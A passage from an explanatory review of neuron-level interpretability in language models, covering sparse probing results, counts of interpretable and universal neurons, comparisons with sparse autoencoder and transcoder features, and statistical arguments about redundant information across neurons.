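To test whether the models use these neurons, the researchers set them to zero one at a time. Removing one neuron from the smallest model increased its prediction error on French text by 8% on average, and removing a context neuron generally had little effect outside its context. In the largest model, removing one context neuron increased the error by only 0.2%. The largest model has 43 times as many hidden neurons as the smallest, so each may matter less, or others may serve the same function. The example neurons from the largest model also respond to text sources rather than languages, so size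 may not be the only reason for the difference.

The French neuron also responded to French names in English text, which fits its main role. But it is hard to prove that a neuron has only one meaning, because it might also respond to something so rare that no reasonable sample of text would reveal it.

### Facts about people and false statements

The facts about people are the study's clearest semantic test. The labels came from Wikidata, a public database, and covered occupation, sport, gender, political party and whether the person was alive. The probe used only the surname tokens, which made it harder to guess gender from a first name, and no name appeared more than three times in a dataset.

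In the largest model, single neurons distinguished players of different sports. Gurnee and colleagues calculated each neuron's average activation for every token in the vocabulary and found that most of these neurons responded to words about the sport in general, including its athletes. The neuron labelled as ice hockey seemed to respond to Canada. These neurons carry meaning, but their labels describe it only roughly.

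If a probe does badly with one neuron but well with several, superposition is only one possible explanation. A probe for athletes might need five neurons because each responds to a different sport. Researchers can recognise this case because only one of the five is usually active for any athlete. The property might also combine simpler ones. A probe for living female footballers could need three neurons, one each for "living", "female" and "footballer", even if each neuron has a single clear meaning.

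The fact neurons also didn't seem essential, since deleting any one of them barely affected the model's ability to classify people by gender, occupation or whether they were alive when given a few examples in the prompt. Either the model had already worked out the fact in an earlier layer, or other neurons could replace the missing one.

False statements gave a very different result. Gurnee and colleagues expected to find a "falsehood" neuron using a dataset of true and false completions of factual sentences. Probes on small sets of neurons did badly, and accuracy kept improving up to about 1,024 neurons, where it reached 90% in the best layer. In the largest model, this would be about 6% of a layer's 16,384 hidden neurons.

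In the main experiments, 1,024 neurons also passed the filter, so the probe may have stopped improving at that number because it had no more neurons to add. The researchers suspect that the probe detected signs of an unexpected completion rather than falsehood itself. Either way, the result shows that a small set of neurons is not always enough to recover a label, even when a larger probe can recover it.

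### How the sets change with model size

To study the effect of scale, the researchers reduced *k* from 256 to 1 for every property in all seven models. On average, larger models needed fewer neurons for the same performance, but this varied by category. Facts about people and programming languages became more concentrated as models grew, while compound words and parts of speech changed little. Some simple text features were more concentrated in the smallest models.

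Gurnee and colleagues suggest that two opposing processes occur as models grow. A larger model can dedicate neurons to properties that a smaller one represents poorly or not at all, so a probe needs fewer neurons to detect them. It can also split one broad neuron into several specific ones. A small model might have one neuron for words in capitals, while a large one has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in code and shouting. A probe for capitals then needs more neurons in the large model, although each neuron has a clearer meaning. The number of neurons a probe needs is therefore an unreliable measure of how clearly a model represents a property.

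### Whether neurons are better units than random mixtures

In theory, the nonlinearity gives hidden neurons a privileged basis. Gurnee and colleagues tested whether this matters in practice by multiplying the activations of four early layers in the one-billion-parameter model by random matrices, one for each layer. Each new coordinate was a random mixture of all 8,192 hidden neurons in the layer. This serves the same purpose as a rotation, though it is not strictly one because the new coordinates are not exactly at right angles.

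They then trained one-coordinate probes for the 21 compound words on the original neurons and on the mixtures, and compared the 50 best of each. Averaged over five random matrices, the neurons did better than the mixtures, which would not be expected if the neurons were arbitrary coordinates. Usually between one and five neurons stood out for a compound, but the rest of the top 50 also had high scores.

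Probes with more than one coordinate generally had lower prediction error on the original neurons. The error fell steadily as *k* increased, then levelled off abruptly at a point that may indicate how many neurons the model uses for a compound.

So dividing a layer into individual neurons is not arbitrary, at least for this task. But the neurons that beat the random mixtures were polysemantic, responding to many unrelated phrases, so a property can line up with particular neurons that it shares with other properties.

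More recent evidence comes from transcoders, networks trained to reproduce a feed-forward block's output from its input using a larger set of rarely active features. Their training doesn't explicitly require these features to match neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, trained pairs of transcoders on one layer of Google's Gemma 3 4B, changing only the random starting values. When each had 32,000 features, about 9,800 appeared in both. About 7,600 of these resembled a single hidden neuron, both in the input they detected and in the output they added.

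When the two transcoders had a million features each, 22,000 features appeared in both, and 10,500 of those resembled a neuron. Much of what the training reliably found was therefore already present as neurons. In several models, features resembling neurons were rare in the early layers and common from about the middle onwards, which fits the finding that superposition is strongest early on. Hidden neurons also seem useful for tracing computations, since Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, needed far fewer of them than output dimensions of the same blocks.

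### Single-neuron probes in newer models

Sparse probing has since become a standard test for comparing neurons with learned features. Many studies use a collection of 113 yes-or-no tasks from *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). Some of these tasks are about meaning, such as sentiment, toxicity and factual recall, but others are about the language of a text or properties of code.

In October 2026, Shabalin and Piotrowski published results for hidden neurons on these tasks. They treated each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate units because, in recent models, a hidden neuron can activate strongly in either direction, often for unrelated reasons. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the probe scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

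| Model | 1 neuron | 4 neurons | 16 neurons | 1 transcoder feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.883 | 0.908 | 0.925 | 0.843 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.877 | 0.899 | 0.919 | 0.849 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.876 | 0.902 | 0.921 | 0.829 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.861 | 0.888 | 0.906 | 0.817 |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 0.837 | 0.866 | 0.886 | 0.785 |

One neuron scored higher than one transcoder feature in every model, and adding 15 more neurons raised the score by only four or five points. The absolute scores are probably a little too high because the researchers used the test data to choose the best layer for each task. Another table in the paper gives lower values, such as 0.856 for one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, but neurons still score higher than transcoder features.

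Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 hidden neurons in each of its 32 layers, so one neuron is about 0.0002% of the total. The result doesn't mean that this share is sufficient for sentiment or toxicity, because the researchers fixed the number of neurons in advance and an AUC of 0.883 still leaves many errors.

A more serious reason for caution is that probes can be almost as accurate on an untrained layer as on a trained one. Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, ran a similar test that allows one, two or five neurons, and included untrained feed-forward layers with random weights. In a middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, probes were 87.6% accurate on the trained hidden neurons, 87.9% on SAE features and 83.7% on the random layer. In Gemma 2 2B, the figures were 82.7%, 84.6% and 79.8%.

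So training added only three or four points to the hidden neurons' score. A random, untrained layer still produces different activations for different words, and a probe can often guess a text's sentiment or topic from a few telling words. Ye and colleagues likewise conclude that the probes can pick up unintended signals in the data. A high score with few neurons may therefore mean that the task is easy. The difference from an untrained layer's score is better evidence that the neurons have learned something about meaning.

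Different kinds of learned features also perform similarly on the 113 tasks. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) reports only marginal gains over existing sparse autoencoders, and *Beyond SAEs* (2026) finds that a new method performs about as well as the best existing autoencoders when the probe uses one or five features.

Compound words are an exception to the good results for neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski extended the original experiment from 21 word pairs to 1,500. In the first six layers of Gemma 3 4B, the best single neuron had an average AUC of 0.85 to 0.89, and eight neurons together reached 0.98 to 0.99. But the text that most strongly activated each selected neuron contained the right word pair in none of the 1,500 cases, compared with 75.6% for transcoder features. The neurons could distinguish "social security" from similar pairs, but other text always activated them more strongly.

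The same check gave a different result for Gemma 4 26B-A4B, a mixture-of-experts model. Such models divide much of each feed-forward block into many small blocks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. This one has about 90,000 hidden neurons in the experts of each layer, while Gemma 3 4B has 10,240 per layer. For 20.1% of the word pairs, the selected expert neuron activated most strongly on the right pair. This is preliminary evidence that a model with many more neurons can dedicate more of them to specific phrases.

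### Semantic relations between words

Most of these tasks concern what a single word or text is about. In *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (March 2026), Diera and Scherp studied how two words are related in meaning. They took 1,000 pairs from WordNet for each of four relations, plus 1,000 unrelated pairs, and put them into short sentences such as "The word A relates to B". No word appeared in both the training and the test data.

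The models were Pythia-70M, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B. An ordinary linear probe first predicted the relation from all of a layer's output dimensions, averaged over the sentence. With five possible labels, guessing would be right about 20% of the time. The table gives the accuracy in the best layer.

| Relation | Example | Pythia-70M | GPT-2 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | happy / sad | 68% | 73% | 98% |
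| Hyponym (more specific) | dog / beagle | 58% | 64% | 84% |
| Hypernym (more general) | dog / animal | 54% | 56% | 75% |
| Synonym | happy / joyful | 49% | 54% | 74% |

Diera and Scherp used sparse autoencoders with 32,768 features per layer to find out how compactly the models represent each relation. They ranked the features by probe weight and, for each relation, selected 256 (0.8%) in Llama and 296 (0.9%) in the smaller models.

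These percentages are a poor measure of the smallest sufficient set. The researchers limited the selection to 1% of the features, or 327, and chose the smallest number they tested that had at least 90% of the effect of those 327 on the probe. They did not compare the chosen features' effect with that of all 32,768. The smaller models needed 296 of the 327 features to reach 90%, so the effect grew roughly in proportion to the number of features. If a few features had produced most of the effect, a much smaller set would have been enough.

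The selected features influenced the probe in Llama. Adding a relation's features to the representations of unrelated pairs raised the share of those pairs that the probe assigned to that relation by 66 to 79 percentage points. Deleting the features from pairs that had the relation meant that the probe no longer detected it in 62% of cases for antonyms, 41% for hyponyms, 35% for hypernyms and 24% for synonyms. Random sets of features of the same size had less than a tenth of the effect. In the two smaller models, the effects were weak or unstable.

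Adding the hypernym features therefore had a strong effect, but deleting them often left the probe with enough evidence. Diera and Scherp conclude that hypernymy is spread redundantly over many features, while hyponymy depends on a more compact set. The difference between 35% and 41% is small, but deletion also reduced the probe's preference for the correct relation about five times as much for hyponyms as for hypernyms.

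The researchers measured all these effects on the probe's predictions and did not test whether the same changes would alter the text Llama produces. The counts also refer to SAE features, each of which is a direction that can involve many output dimensions. Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 output dimensions per layer, and 256 features could easily involve all of them, so the 0.8% figure can't be converted into a share of neurons.

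## Counts of interpretable neurons across whole networks

Probing starts with a property and looks for the neurons that carry it. Researchers can also start with the neurons and count how many have a meaning they can put into words. For hidden neurons, the share ranges from about 0.3% in a model released in 2019 to roughly 90% in one released in 2025. Newer models may be easier to understand, but the two counts also differ in the quality of the descriptions, the range of activations examined and the standard for success.

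### How to score a description

At OpenAI, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, automated the work with GPT-4. GPT-4 receives passages of text with the neuron's activation on each token, and writes a short description. An example in The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI* is "Fires when referring to movies, characters, and entertainment". A simulator, which is also a language model, then gets the description and some new text, and predicts the neuron's activation on each token. The score is the correlation between the real activations *a* and the simulated ones *s*:

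$$r = \frac{\operatorname{cov}(a, s)}{\sigma_a\,\sigma_s}$$

A score of 1 means the simulated activations rise and fall exactly in proportion to the real ones, and 0 means they have no linear relation. The square of the score is the share of the variation that the simulation accounts for, so a score of 0.8 corresponds to 64%.

Strong activations dominate this score. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 10 on the names of Canadian cities, 2 on words about hockey and 0 on everything else. From the description "Canadian cities", the simulator predicts 10 for cities and 0 for all other tokens. In a sample of 100 tokens with ten cities and ten hockey words, the score is 0.98, although the description misses half of the tokens that activate the neuron. If the sample instead has one city and 40 hockey words, the score for the same neuron and description falls to 0.68.

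### OpenAI's survey of GPT-2 XL

OpenAI published descriptions and scores for all 307,200 hidden neurons of GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019. Just over 1,000 neurons, or about 0.3%, had a description that scored at least 0.8. The vast majority of descriptions scored poorly. Cammarata recalls a figure of 1.7% from the same project, by its most generous measure. That would be about 5,200 neurons, so the count varies about fivefold depending on the measure.

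Average scores also rose with more capable explainer models, and rose again when GPT-4 proposed possible counterexamples and revised its descriptions after seeing the neuron's activations on them. Human descriptions still scored higher than GPT-4's. The method worked less well on larger models, possibly because neurons in later layers are harder to describe. The 0.3% is therefore the share of neurons that GPT-4 could describe well in 2023, and the share with a describable meaning could be much higher.

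The same count could also be too high. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) applied two stricter tests to OpenAI's descriptions. The observational test requires a neuron to activate on all text that refers to the described concept and on no other text. The intervention test requires the neuron to be part of how the concept affects the model's output. Even the descriptions GPT-4 was most confident in had high error rates on the first test and little or no success on the second.

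A well-described neuron does not necessarily carry meaning in the semantic sense, since a description such as "commas after a number" could score very well. OpenAI found most of the well-described neurons uninteresting, and the count of 1,000 does not separate meaning from grammar, spelling or punctuation.

### Neurons that recur when training is repeated

Researchers can also count meaningful neurons without describing them. They train the same network several times from different random starting values and look for neurons in one copy that have close counterparts in the others. Such neurons are unlikely to be accidents of one training run. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, hypothesised that these universal neurons would be more likely to have a single meaning, so their number might approximate the number of independently meaningful neurons.

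They compared five copies of GPT-2 Medium on 100 million tokens. For each hidden neuron *i* in one copy, they calculated its excess correlation with the four others:

$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{m}\left(\max_{j \in N(m)} \rho_{i,j} \;-\; \max_{j \in N_R(m)} \bar{\rho}_{i,j}\right)$$

The first term is the correlation between neuron *i* and its best match among the neurons of copy *m*. The second is the correlation between neuron *i* and its best match after a random matrix has mixed the neurons in each layer of that copy. Subtracting the second term removes the similarity that would exist even if individual neurons had no special status. A neuron whose best match has a correlation of 0.8 in every copy, and 0.2 after mixing, has an excess correlation of 0.6.

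Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons, or 1.3%, had an excess correlation above 0.5. The share was also 1.3% in Pythia-160M but 4.2% in GPT-2 Small. Gurnee and colleagues note that there is no principled threshold for calling a neuron universal. In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), Nandan, Chou and colleagues tried three thresholds on five copies of GPT-2 Small at three points during training.

| Training steps | Share above 0.6 | Share above 0.5 | Share above 0.4 |
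|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.00% | 4.74% | 9.58% |
| 200,000 | 2.35% | 5.56% | 10.99% |
| 300,000 | 2.41% | 5.71% | 11.33% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.6 to 0.4 makes the share almost five times as large, while tripling the training raises it by about a fifth. The two studies' figures for GPT-2 Small differ even at the same threshold of 0.5, at 4.2% and 5.7%. Nandan and colleagues used only five million tokens, stopped three quarters of the way through training, and compared copies in pairs instead of averaging over all four. Over 80% of the universal neurons they found at one point in training were still universal at the next.

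A neuron can have a clear meaning and still fail this test. For example, one copy might have a single neuron for all months, while another divides the months evenly among four neurons. If months are rare and each neuron is either on or off, the correlation between the single neuron and any of the four is about √(1/4), or 0.5. Once the baseline is subtracted, the single neuron doesn't count as universal, although both copies represent months.

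The universal neurons usually had clear interpretations, but many of these interpretations were not about meaning. Gurnee and colleagues wrote several hundred automatic tests, each with a yes-or-no label for every token, and measured how much of the variation in a neuron's activation each label accounts for. For example, if 10% of tokens are plural, and a neuron's activation averages 5 on those and 0 on the rest with a variance of 1 in both groups, the label accounts for 69% of the variation.

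The most common type was the unigram neuron, which activates on one particular word or part of a word. The same model often had several near-duplicate neurons for the same word. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* also describes neurons for 18 letters of the alphabet, for the previous token, and for grammatical features such as plurals and verb forms. Many neurons did respond to topics or contexts, including one each for places in Canada, Japan and Latin America. But topics are hard to test for automatically, and Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that their labels missed many interpretable neurons, so there is no reliable figure for the share of universal neurons that are semantic.

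Universal neurons were usually inactive and occasionally had very high activations, as one would expect of a detector for something specific. For other neurons, the inputs to the nonlinearity mostly followed a bell curve. A mixture of many weak signals can produce a bell curve, so this is not evidence that these neurons carry no meaning.

### Neurons that never activate

Dead neurons, which never activate on any text in a large sample, are the clearest candidates for neurons without meaning. In 2023, Voita and colleagues described dead neurons in Meta's OPT models, along with neurons that detect particular tokens or n-grams (short sequences of tokens). They also found neurons that track a token's position in the text, and Gurnee and colleagues found similar ones in the first three layers of GPT-2 Medium.

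A very specialised neuron can look dead in a small or narrow sample. If a neuron responds to something that occurs on average once in ten million tokens, it has a 37% chance of staying inactive throughout a sample of ten million tokens. In a sample of 100 million tokens, the chance is less than one in 20,000.

The definition also suits OPT better than GPT-2. OPT's nonlinearity sets every negative input to exactly zero, so a neuron is either active or not. GPT-2's gives small negative values instead, so researchers have to choose how close to zero counts as inactive.

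### Neurons compared with sparse autoencoder features

Researchers began to look for meaning in learned features instead of neurons partly because these counts were low. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three sparse autoencoders on the residual stream in the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. The autoencoders had about one million, four million and 34 million features.

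The researchers compared 100 random features with 100 random neurons. Claude 3 Opus wrote a description of each and used it to predict activations on new text, much as GPT-4 had done for GPT-2 XL. The features scored significantly higher on average. They also scored higher on a separate rating of how well the descriptions matched the text. When the researchers inspected 50 random neurons and 50 random features themselves, they found that the neurons typically activated in several unrelated contexts.

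Templeton and colleagues also tested whether the features were just copies of neurons. For 82% of a random sample of features, no hidden neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3. This shows that the features differ from neurons, but not that the neurons are meaningless. If a neuron responds to ten equally rare things and a feature responds to only one of them, their correlation is about √(1/10), or 0.32, whether the ten things are unrelated or are all kinds of car. The researchers also compared a random set of features with their best-matching neurons and saw almost no resemblance in meaning, which is stronger evidence.

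The comparison is between averages, so it doesn't show what share of neurons is interpretable. It also favours features over neurons, because an autoencoder with a million features can have separate features for things that one neuron has to cover together, and a narrow feature is easier to describe.

Templeton and colleagues found that features generally became less specific as their activations weakened. One feature activates most strongly on references to the Golden Gate Bridge, but also weakly on other San Francisco landmarks. The share of features that never activated on a sample of ten million tokens ranged from about 2% in the smallest autoencoder to 65% in the largest. The number of features in an autoencoder is therefore a poor estimate of how many meanings the model represents.

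### More than one description per neuron

In 2024, Choi and colleagues generated several candidate descriptions for each hidden neuron of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and used a simulator to choose among them. According to *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026), these descriptions scored better than human ones on automated measures, whereas GPT-4's descriptions in 2023 were worse than human ones.

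That paper also gives each neuron two descriptions, one for positive activations and one for negative. In recent models, a hidden neuron multiplies a gate signal, which controls whether the neuron activates, by a second signal, which determines whether the activation is positive or negative. The method breaks the weights behind both signals into components associated with groups of words, and Gemini 2.0 Flash combines these components into the two descriptions.

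*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) allows a neuron to have any number of meanings. One language model reads the texts that activate the neuron most strongly and lists every plausible cause of the activation. A second model breaks the list into single conditions, and a clustering step groups similar conditions into meanings. Another model then writes a description of each meaning, tests how well it predicts the neuron's activations, and revises it over about five rounds. The table gives the range over four layers of each model studied.

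| Model | Average meanings per neuron | Score before revision | Score after revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.5 to 5.5 | 0.33 to 0.46 | 0.39 to 0.52 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.2 to 2.5 | 0.45 to 0.60 | 0.55 to 0.66 |
| Qwen3 4B | 2.3 to 2.4 | 0.46 to 0.49 | 0.56 to 0.59 |

The revisions raised the scores by 0.05 to 0.10 in every layer. Both versions split each neuron into the same meanings, so the gain comes from better wording. This is evidence that a low score can result from a poor description.

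The number of meanings is less certain. The first model is designed to include every plausible cause, and the clustering step sets how similar two conditions must be to count as one meaning. If it separates "French cities" from "French rivers", a neuron for French geography counts as having two meanings. The method also counts a rare, weak meaning the same as the main one. An average of five in Llama therefore doesn't mean that a typical neuron has five equally important and unrelated functions.

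### Consistency instead of a description

A neuron may contribute reliably to a type of task even if nobody can describe it. *RACE* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) estimated how consistently neurons contribute in models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The tasks were mainly coding and mathematics, so the results concern abilities more than word meanings.

For each token, they multiplied the neuron's activation by the vector it adds to the residual stream, then measured how far this contribution points in the same direction as the combined output of the whole feed-forward block. They did the same for units in the attention modules. A positive value means that the neuron supports what the block is doing, and a negative one means that it works against it. The neuron's score is a cautious estimate of its average contribution:

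$$\text{score} = \max\left(0,\ \mu - t\,\sigma_\mu\right)$$

Here μ is the estimated average, σ_μ is the uncertainty about it, and *t* sets the level of caution. For example, if two neurons both contribute 1 on average over 100 observations, the one with a standard deviation of 0.5 scores about 0.92, while the one with a standard deviation of 5 scores about 0.17, because a few large values may account for its average.

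Wang and colleagues use the scores to rank neurons, not to count how many are consistent. A count of neurons with scores above zero would depend on the amount of data. A neuron with an average of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 1 scores zero after 100 observations and about 0.05 after 1,000. With enough text, nearly any neuron whose true average is positive would score above zero.

A neuron can also be consistent for a task because it is consistent on all inputs. The researchers therefore include an optional step that removes neurons with high scores on a reference set of other text. The number of neurons that seem specific to code depends on what that set contains and how many neurons the researchers remove.

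### Unrelated meanings or related ones

The highest estimate comes from Cammarata, who started the OpenAI project that produced the low estimates. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neuron poles had one main function, often with minor related ones. Another 7% had two related functions, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood.

Cammarata attributes most apparent polysemanticity to recursive generalisation. During training, a neuron that detects one pattern starts to respond to a neighbouring pattern, then to a neighbour of that one. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", later "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last patterns would call the neuron polysemantic.

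Under superposition, a network puts unrelated patterns together in a neuron only because they rarely interfere. It could have grouped them in many other ways, so the grouping tells researchers almost nothing. Recursive generalisation instead implies that each new pattern a neuron detects should be related to something it already detected. Researchers can look for these links by following neurons through training. Cammarata did this with retrained versions of InceptionV1, an old image model, and found that even the neurons that were hardest to interpret had expanded to patterns close to those they already detected.

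The essay also attributes the problem to the design of older networks. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were after the architecture was changed and the model size and training data were kept the same. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that the neurons of AlexNet, another old image model, were a worse basis for explanations than the main directions in which its activations vary. This would be expected if older designs were the problem, but superposition could also explain it.

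Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on definitions. Including weaker activations brings in more related patterns. A neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines. Some of its responses looked unrelated because the analysis tool covered only earlier text and missed that the next word was "boat". In samples that Cammarata examined more closely, about 97% of the neurons were not arbitrary mixtures when only strong activations were considered.

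How closely related a neuron's responses must be to count as one function is partly a matter of choice. The link between "iy" and "do it yourself" is real, but it comes from the neuron's history, and the two share no meaning. People who agree on how the neuron behaves could still count it as one function with an offshoot, which raises the share of clean neurons, or as two meanings, which lowers it.

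The share also depends on whether poles or whole neurons are counted. If 90% of poles have one main function, and a neuron's two poles are independent, then both poles have one main function in only 81% of neurons. Many of those neurons would still have two functions, one for each sign. OpenAI counted each neuron as one unit with one description, so its 0.3% and Cammarata's 90% do not measure the same thing. inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study to test the 90% claim.

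### Descriptions that predict strong activations

Tigges and colleagues tested descriptions more formally in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. They traced which earlier neurons cause a neuron to activate and which later ones use its output, and grouped these connections into modes. Most neurons had either one mode or one that was far more important than the rest. This doesn't necessarily contradict Liu and colleagues' averages of two to five meanings, because a simple count would give five meanings to a neuron with one mode responsible for 95% of its effect and four minor ones.

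Research agents then ran experiments on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Given only a neuron's description, a language model could distinguish passages that activate that neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. It could also write passages that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a sample of ten billion tokens.

Random text makes the first test fairly easy. If a neuron responds only to Colorado, the description "American states" would still do well, because most random passages mention no state. The accuracy may also overstate how well the model would do in practice. Suppose the model is right 95% of the time, both on passages that activate the neuron and on those that don't, and one passage in 100 activates it. Then only about 16% of the passages the model picks out would activate the neuron.

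The descriptions are best for strong activations, those above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. These make up about 6% of a neuron's activations but account for most of its influence on the rest of the network. Testing only this range is reasonable if the aim is to explain what the model does, but it provides less evidence about information in weaker activations, which a probe could still use.

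Part of the neurons' apparent clarity could also come from how mixture-of-experts models sort text. A router decides which tokens each expert receives, so an expert's neurons never process most of the text. In two other such models, inneratom-ai found that the experts' neurons looked unusually selective on the tokens the router sent them, but looked almost as selective when a standard clustering algorithm grouped the same tokens instead. Tigges and colleagues' model might behave differently, because its router's choices depend much less on which token it receives.

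A description may also fail on unfamiliar text. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, points out that one purpose of interpretability is to predict how a model will behave in untested situations. OpenAI had already warned that even high-scoring descriptions only record a correlation and could do very poorly on text unlike the sample.

### Neurons that a description of inputs misses

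A neuron with no good description may still have a meaning. OpenAI lists several possible reasons why a description might be lacking, including that the neuron represents a concept people have no word for. OpenAI's descriptions also cover only what activates a neuron, not what it does. For example, one neuron that activates on full stops might signal to later layers that the next word needs a capital letter, while another might help to count sentences. Both would get the same high-scoring description despite their different functions.

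Some universal neurons in GPT-2 are much easier to understand from their effects. Gurnee and colleagues found one that makes the model less likely to predict any number between 1700 and 2050, a range that covers most years people write about. Another, in the last layer, barely changes how the model ranks its predictions but makes the model less confident. No semantic label describes this second neuron, even though it has an identifiable function.

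A neuron that seems to have several meanings can also turn out to have a single one when it is interpreted by its effect on the model's output. Shone and Dunlap describe a hidden neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active both for a question about password-cracking software and for one about the Gospels. In both cases the neuron makes the model more likely to write "John", once for the program John the Ripper and once for the author of the fourth Gospel. The automated description by Choi and colleagues doesn't mention this connection.

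## Whether a small sufficient set means the other neurons are empty

A small set of neurons can be sufficient even when every neuron carries the same amount of information. Suppose a probe has to distinguish two equally common senses of a word using a layer of 768 neurons. On every neuron, the average activations for the two senses are 0.6 standard deviations apart, and the random variation around these averages is independent across neurons.

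The best probe adds up the activations and checks which side of the midpoint the total is on. With *k* neurons, the average total for each sense is 0.3*k* standard deviations from the midpoint, but the random variation in the total grows only with √*k*. The accuracy is therefore

$$\text{accuracy}(k) = \Phi\left(\frac{0.3\,k}{\sqrt{k}}\right) = \Phi\left(0.3\sqrt{k}\right)$$

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a value from a standard bell curve is below *x*. One neuron gives an accuracy of 62%, 47 neurons give 98%, and all 768 give practically 100%. A researcher who accepts a loss of two points would report that 6% of the neurons are sufficient. But none of the other 721 neurons is empty, and they contain 15 more sets of 47 that would do just as well.

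A neuron ranking could hide this. With 500 examples of each sense, sampling error alone would make the estimated differences range from about 0.4 to 0.8 standard deviations. The ranking would seem to have a clear top and bottom, but new examples would produce a different order.

Real neurons do not vary independently. If every pair has the same correlation ρ within each sense, the accuracy becomes

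$$\text{accuracy}(k) = \Phi\left(0.3\sqrt{\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}}\right)$$

| Neurons used | Independent | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.8% | 61.8% | 61.8% |
| 10 | 82.9% | 75.4% | 65.7% |
| 47 | 98.0% | 80.8% | 66.3% |
| 100 | 99.9% | 81.8% | 66.4% |
| 768 | 100% | 82.7% | 66.4% |

Random variation that neurons share does not average out, so it limits the probe's accuracy. With a correlation of 0.5, a probe using ten neurons comes within a percentage point of the accuracy it would get from all 768. This makes the sufficient set look even smaller, although the neurons are still equally informative. Other kinds of correlation can help the probe. If the random variation in two neurons is exactly opposite, adding their activations cancels it, and the pair identifies the sense every time.

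### Random and bottom-ranked neurons

If all neurons were equally informative, a random set would do as well as the top-ranked ones. Durrani and colleagues tested this by keeping the top 20%, the bottom 20% or a random 20% of a model's output dimensions and setting the rest to zero.

| Model and task | About | All | Top 20% | Random 20% | Bottom 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, semantic tags | meaning | 92.09% | 84.32% | 64.28% | 59.02% |
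| XLNet, semantic tags | meaning | 92.64% | 90.70% | 72.14% | 25.37% |
| T-ELMo, semantic tags | meaning | 91.94% | 84.16% | 66.15% | 36.14% |
| ELMo, semantic tags | meaning | 93.29% | 81.23% | 75.82% | 58.32% |
| BERT, parts of speech | grammar | 96.04% | 90.16% | 28.45% | 16.86% |
| BERT, CCG supertags | grammar | 92.16% | 75.13% | 71.11% | 59.13% |

The top 20% of neurons did best in every case, but their lead varied greatly. For CCG supertags in BERT, random neurons came within about four points of them. Durrani and colleagues attribute this to the complexity of the task, which they say spreads the information redundantly across the network.

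These scores are better evidence about the original probe than about the neurons. The researchers did not retrain the probe after zeroing the other dimensions, so its weights were still those fitted to all of them. They had also chosen the probe's penalties partly to widen the gap between the top and bottom neurons. In their 2023 experiment, a probe retrained on 499 random dimensions of BERT reached 90.01% on semantic tags. Retraining therefore removed most of the apparent loss, even with a quarter as many neurons.

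The 90% does not prove that random neurons carry much meaning, though. In the translation-model experiments, guessing each word's most frequent tag was right 84.2% of the time. A few hundred random dimensions probably contain enough information to identify many words, and knowing the word is enough for a probe to get most tags right.

For grammar, the ranking of neurons can make almost no difference. Arps, Samih and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for Constituency Structure in Neural Language Models*, studied how RoBERTa represents constituency, the grouping of words into phrases. One task was to predict whether a word begins, continues or ends a phrase, or is a phrase by itself. They trained new probes on the top-ranked, bottom-ranked and randomly chosen neurons, and all three were about equally accurate. Any 20% to 30% of the neurons was enough to match the full representation.

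That share is still 2,000 to 3,000 output dimensions, so differences might be clearer in much smaller sets. Arps and colleagues also replaced words to make grammatical but nonsensical sentences, and found that probes trained on these ranked different neurons highest. They took this as a sign that grammar and meaning use different neurons. But if nearly any large set works, the two rankings could differ substantially even if grammar and meaning share neurons.

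Sets chosen without regard to the task can also be enough when the task depends on meaning. A text embedding is a single vector that represents a whole passage, used for tasks such as classifying texts or finding relevant documents. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) reports that two embedding models classified texts almost as well with only their first eight output dimensions (0.2% of the total), which had not been selected for being informative, as with all of them. Not all embeddings are this redundant, since another model, E5-large, lost about 13 points with only its first 128 dimensions. *When Is 0.1% Enough?* (2026) cites work by Takeshita and colleagues in which removing a random half of the dimensions did little harm to classification or retrieval.

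The most systematic study of random sets, *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations* (Nanda, Speicher and colleagues, 2023), trained linear probes on random neurons from the layer just before the output of image models. In ResNet50, probes on a random 20% of that layer's 2,048 neurons came within 5% of the full layer's accuracy at recognising ten kinds of object. Different random sets gave very similar results, so the information was not concentrated in a few neurons that only some sets included.

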